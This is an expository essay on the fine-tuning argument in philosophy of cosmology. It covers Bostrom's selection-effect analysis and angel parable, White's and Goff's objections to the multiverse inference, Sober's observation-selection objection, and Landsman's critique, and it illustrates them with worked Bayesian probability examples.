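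## Bostrom's alternative: selection effects in place of surprise

People disagree about whether the person in the incubator should be surprised, and it is hard to argue anyone out of such an intuition. Bostrom looked for a general account of surprise that would settle the matter, decided that none would, and turned to probabilities instead. If surprise is irrelevant, neither side's argument settles the original dispute, since Leslie and van Inwagen argue from surprise and Carlson and Olsson answer with nonheredity.

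### Why Bostrom gives up on surprise

Bostrom begins with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's remark that to say 1,000 heads in a row are not due to chance is to say that we would change our beliefs about the coin if we saw them. But Ramsey does not say which events *ought* to change our beliefs, and people disagree about this in the case of the constants.

Horwich's conditions seem to fill the gap, because they require a rival hypothesis that would make the event nearly certain. *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* tests them on two cases. Let E be the fact that our cosmos permits life, and let K be a multiverse hypothesis chosen so that P(E|K) ≈ 1. If E also sharply lowers the probability of the chance hypothesis, and K is not too improbable beforehand, then E counts as surprising. Suppose instead that our cosmos contained nothing but one particular pattern of radiation, which is also extremely improbable,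 and call this fact E#. If we make the same assumptions about E#, it counts as surprising too.

That is the wrong result, so anyone who relies on Horwich's conditions has to say that the probabilities differ in the two cases. They may differ, but this needs an argument, and it would be circular to argue that they differ because life is surprising and radiation is not. If we have an independent argument for the probabilities, we no longer need surprise. Suppose that P(K) is 0.001, P(E|K) is 1, and P(E|not-K) is one in a million. By Bayes' rule, P(K|E) is then about 99.9%, whether or not anyone is surprised.

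Schlesinger's tornado example does not change this. Bostrom replies, much as Baras does, that surprise is ultimately psychological, so no simple definition is likely to fit every case.

In a 2003 review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Neil Manson thinks Bostrom gave up too soon, because Horwich's conditions do make fine-tuning surprising if the rival is design. This seems right, and it limits the charge of circularity. A designer who wants life would make E likely and E# unlikely, so we can justify treating them differently without appealing to surprise. But this justification is a claim about likelihoods, so we can put it directly into Bayes' rule. Bostrom's charge is most damaging to arguments from surprise to a multiverse, since it is less obvious why many cosmoi should make life in ours likely but not radiation.

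### The angel and the messenger

Bostrom answers that we have to consider how we got the evidence. He asks you to imagine that you are an angel. God has gone away to create either one cosmos or many, and you give each possibility a probability of 50%. A messenger then tells you that a certain cosmos, α, exists, without saying whether there are others. Your conclusion should depend on how the messenger chose what to report.

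- **Case 1.** The messenger visited any one of the cosmoi that God had created, and it happened to be α. You were bound to hear about some cosmos, so the news does not favour a multiverse.
- **Case 2.** The messenger set out to discover whether α in particular existed. If the messenger picked α at random from a long list of possible cosmoi, its existence does favour a multiverse, because the more cosmoi God created, the likelier it was that α would be among them.
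- **Case 3a.** The messenger looked for a cosmos with observers and found α, and you know that God meant to create at least one such cosmos. Again you were bound to hear about one, and the probability of a multiverse stays at 50%.
- **Case 3b.** The messenger looked for a cosmos with observers and found α, but God had no such plan, and each cosmos had only a small chance of containing observers. The news now favours a multiverse, because with a single cosmos there would probably have been nothing to report.

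Bostrom gives no figures for case 3b, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose each cosmos independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing observers. If there is only one cosmos, the report has a probability of 0.001. With N cosmoi, the probability that at least one has observers is 1 − 0.999^N. With a prior of 50%, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| Cosmoi in the multiverse | Probability that at least one has observers | Probability of the multiverse after the report |
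|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 99.9% |

Going from 10,000 cosmoi to a million barely raises the probability that there are observers, because 10,000 already make observers nearly certain. The report is evidence that there are enough cosmoi for at least one to have observers, but not that there are as many as possible.

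Bostrom argues that the messenger is no more likely to report α if the multiverse is larger. A larger multiverse makes α more likely to exist, but it also makes the messenger less likely to choose α, and the two effects cancel. Suppose that there are n possible cosmoi with observers, all equally likely to exist, and that k of them do. The probability that α exists is k/n, and the probability that the messenger then reports α rather than another is 1/k. The probability that the messenger reports α is the product of these, which is 1/n whatever the value of k.

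Of the three cases, case 3 is closest to our own position, because it reflects both that we can observe only what exists and that nobody observes a barren cosmos. Case 1 leaves out the second restriction. Case 2 does not fit, because nobody picked our cosmos from a list and then checked whether it existed. If chance set the constants, and few settings permit life, the relevant version of case 3 is 3b. If something guaranteed that there would be life, the relevant version is 3a, and our existence is no evidence for further cosmoi. Bostrom adds that the analogy would be more accurate still if the messenger picked a random observer, which would favour heavily populated cosmoi.

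Unlike us, the angel exists whatever God creates, and would have heard about whichever cosmos had observers. If another cosmos had permitted life instead of ours, we would presumably have heard nothing, because we would not have existed.

### Whether other cosmoi make ours likelier to permit life

Ian Hacking raised the best-known objection to the multiverse argument in 1987. A gambler walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that evening. This is a mistake, because earlier rolls do not make a double six on *this* roll more likely. Hacking called it the inverse gambler's fallacy and thought that people make the same mistake when they infer from our universe's constants that a long series of universes came before it. Leslie and two other philosophers replied that the gambler could have seen any result, whereas we could only have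 seen a life-permitting universe. If the gambler had to wait outside until someone rolled a double six, being let in would be evidence of many rolls.

Roger White restated the objection in 2000 in a form that does not depend on what the gambler could have seen. Suppose there are n equally probable settings of the constants, and only one permits life. More cosmoi make it more probable that *some* cosmos permits life, but the probability that ours does is 1/n however many others there are. Since we know that ours does, White argues, we should not fall back on the weaker fact that some cosmos does when we assess the multiverse hypothesis. Similarly, suppose White wakes up feeling sick. If Adam got drunk last night, it is more likely that *someone* in the room feels sick, but White's own sickness gives him no reason to believe that Adam got drunk.

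Bostrom replies with an argument from symmetry. On White's view, learning that some cosmos permits life raises the probability of M, but learning that this cosmos is α lowers it again. Learning that it was another cosmos, say β, would therefore have raised the probability further. Bostrom sees no reason why α's permitting life should support M less than β's would.

A small example suggests that there is a reason. Suppose that either α exists alone or α and β both exist, that these possibilities are equally probable, and that each cosmos has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of permitting life. If you learn only that some cosmos permits life, the probability of two cosmoi rises to about two thirds. If you learn that α does, it stays at one half, since α is equally likely to permit life either way. If you learn that β does, it rises to one, since β exists only if there are two. The example also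 answers Bostrom's point that E′ could not support a multiverse if one cosmos carried no information about another, because E′ supports the multiverse here even though the two cosmoi are independent.

The example takes for granted that α exists on both hypotheses, and Bostrom could reject this. We only know that α exists because it permits life and we live in it. If a single cosmos might just as well have been β, the symmetry returns. But α is then more likely to exist if there are more cosmoi, and this would be true even if α contained only radiation. Bostrom sees that this would make any cosmos evidence for a multiverse, which is why he needs the cancelling effects in the angel parable. The disagreement with White is therefore about whether we should take the existence of our cosmos for granted when we weigh the evidence.

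Bostrom also objects that White treats the cosmoi as independent rolls of a die, although most actual multiverse theories do not. In theories based on inflation, for instance, the cosmoi form in a shared background space, so the properties of one may be evidence about the properties of others. This criticism is fair, but it does not show that those properties would be evidence for a larger number of cosmoi.

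Manson agrees with Bostrom about White but finds a tension in Bostrom's book. Bostrom later says that when a specific piece of evidence and a vaguer one lead to different conclusions, we should follow the specific one, which supports White's argument. Manson thinks this rule is wrong and gives the example of a demographer who reads that three named film stars died in one week and uses the number to estimate the death rate of film stars. The rate does not depend on *those* stars having died, but the estimate is reasonable. Manson also reads Bostrom as never denying that a multiverse leaves the probability of E unchanged, but Bostrom does deny it on page 23 of the printed book, where he concludes that P(M|E) > P(M).

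The demographer's newspaper would have named whichever stars had died, just as the angel's messenger would have reported whichever cosmos had observers. White calls this a "converse" selection effect, a term Goff explains in the 2024 *Synthese* paper that contains the case of Jane and the IVF doctor. In our case, there is a "mere" selection effect if our existence requires a life-permitting cosmos, and a converse one if the existence of any life-permitting cosmos guarantees that we exist. Everyone accepts the mere effect. White and Goff deny the converse effect, because if another cosmos had permitted life, other people would have existed instead of us. If they are right, the parable does not match our situation, and Bostrom's figures do not apply to us.

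Some philosophers answer White by denying that our cosmos could have had different constants. On this view, a cosmos with other constants would have been a different cosmos, so our cosmos is more likely to exist if there are more attempts at producing a cosmos. Goff argues that this answer does not fit the multiverse that physicists discuss most. In that multiverse, space as a whole never stops inflating, but some regions do, and each becomes a "bubble" with its own constants. String theory allows around 10^500 possible arrangements, and random processes determine which one each bubble gets. Goff thinks our bubble is the region of space it grew from, much as an adult is the embryo they grew from. That region could have ended up with other constants, and what happened in other regions had no effect on it.

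Darren Bradley has suggested instead that each of us might have lived in a different cosmos. Goff replies that there are infinitely many possible people, so no finite number of cosmoi makes any particular person's existence more probable. He does not claim to have answered every defence of the multiverse argument, and the dispute is still open. White's objection applies only to the multiverse. A designer who set the constants of *our* cosmos would make it more likely that our cosmos permits life, so Carlson and Olsson would still have to answer the design argument.

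### An observation we were bound to make

Elliott Sober objects that we were bound to observe life-permitting constants, and this objection applies to design as well. If the objection is sound, the observation is equally probable on every hypothesis, so it favours none of them.

This differs from Carlson and Olsson's view that our existence is a coincidence for nobody, though the two are easily confused. Their view is about specifying the outcome in advance, and it does not require the likelihoods to be equal. Carlson and Olsson also let the straw lottery survivor's conclusion depend on the prior probability of rigging. On Sober's reasoning, the prior would seem not to matter in this way, since a survivor was bound to observe the shortest straw and would learn nothing about rigging from it.

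Fumagalli replies that the relevant evidence is the narrowness of the life-permitting range, which surprised physicists who had expected a much wider one. Sober accepted in 2019 that selection effects do not undermine this evidence.

The reply works even if we hold our existence fixed. Suppose that, before anyone had done the physics, a wide range and a narrow range were equally probable. Suppose also that, under chance, life has a probability of one half if the range is wide and one in a million if it is narrow, while a designer guarantees life in both cases. Someone who knows that life exists and attributes it to chance should then give a narrow range a probability of about 1 in 500,000. Someone who attributes it to a designer should still give a narrow range a probability of one half. The discovery that the range is narrow therefore favours the designer by about 250,000 to 1.

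The calculation assumes that a designer is as likely to choose physics with a narrow range as with a wide one. But a designer who wanted life to exist might well prefer a wide range, since it leaves more room for error.

### Landsman's route to the same verdict

Landsman (2015) starts from this expectation in *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, and agrees with Carlson and Olsson that fine-tuning supports neither design nor a multiverse. Landsman, a mathematical physicist, accepts that some of the fine-tuning is real. For instance, the force between nuclear particles must be within about one part in a thousand of its actual strength for stars to produce the carbon and oxygen that life needs. But a benign creator would surely prefer a cosmos robustly suited to life over one that barely permits it. This weakens the case for design, though perhaps not by much. If the designer in the calculation above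 had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a narrow range, the discovery would still favour design by about 500 to 1.

Landsman also argues that the inference to design depends on assuming that life is special, and that people who assume this would point to a creator even if every setting of the constants permitted life. They might, but they would have less reason to, because chance would then account for life-permitting constants as well as a designer could.

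A third argument uses the probabilities of design (D) and of the existence of life (L). If a designer would have at least an even chance of producing life, then P(D) is at most twice P(L). Landsman concludes that if life was extremely improbable beforehand, design was too. The inequality is correct, but P(L) is the probability of life averaged over all the hypotheses, including design. Supporters of design need life to be improbable only *under chance*. Suppose that design has a prior of 0.1 and gives life a probability of one half, while chance gives it one in a million. P(L) is then about 0.05, which is not negligible, and life is still strong evidence for design.

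Landsman sides with Hacking and White against the multiverse. The astronomer Martin Rees had compared our cosmos to a suit that fits, which is no surprise in a shop with a large stock. Landsman replies that we need to explain why a particular suit fits, the one the customer happens to be standing in front of. Following the philosopher Hugh Mellor, Landsman adds that a multiverse could make things more puzzling. If a firing squad misses you, learning that firing squads nearly always hit the other prisoners does not help explain why you survived.

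Landsman thinks that life has been fine-tuned to the cosmos, rather than the cosmos for life. On this view, we should take the constants as given, just as biologists take the Earth as given when they explain how organisms came to suit it. This is close to Carlson and Olsson's appeal to evolution and has the same weakness. Adaptation explains why fish suit water, but in a cosmos of thinning hydrogen there would be nothing to adapt. Carlson and Olsson are content to leave the constants to chance, whereas Landsman suspects that they may turn out to be necessary, because a mathematically consistent theory might not allow any others.

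### Bostrom's two-part answer

Bostrom's answer to whether fine-tuning needs explaining has an easy part and a harder one. The easy part is that we generally prefer theories with few adjustable constants, for reasons that have nothing to do with life as such.

Bostrom thinks fine-tuning for life does add something, for two reasons. First, a designer is a more plausible explanation of a cosmos with observers than of one without. Second, because nobody observes the barren cosmoi, a multiverse theory can make it likely that we observe a fine-tuned cosmos even if hardly any cosmoi are fine-tuned. Without this selection effect, more cosmoi would make it more likely that a given feature exists somewhere, but not that we would observe it.

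Our observation of fine-tuning supports a multiverse theory only if the theory makes it probable that at least one cosmos contains observers, and if typical observers in that multiverse find their own cosmos fine-tuned. Bostrom imagines a multiverse in which life can arise in two separate ranges of constants, one broad and one narrow. If most observers lived in the broad range, the theory would predict that we would find little fine-tuning, so finding a great deal would count against it.

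Bostrom concluded that if a fact "cries out for explanation" when it would be unsatisfactory to put it down to chance, which is nearly Carlson and Olsson's own definition, then fine-tuning meets this standard at least as far as we have good grounds for accepting some theory that would account for it. He considered multiverse theories reasonably promising candidates, but left open that physicists might find a simple single-universe theory that fits the data, in which case the fine-tuning would turn out to be an illusion.
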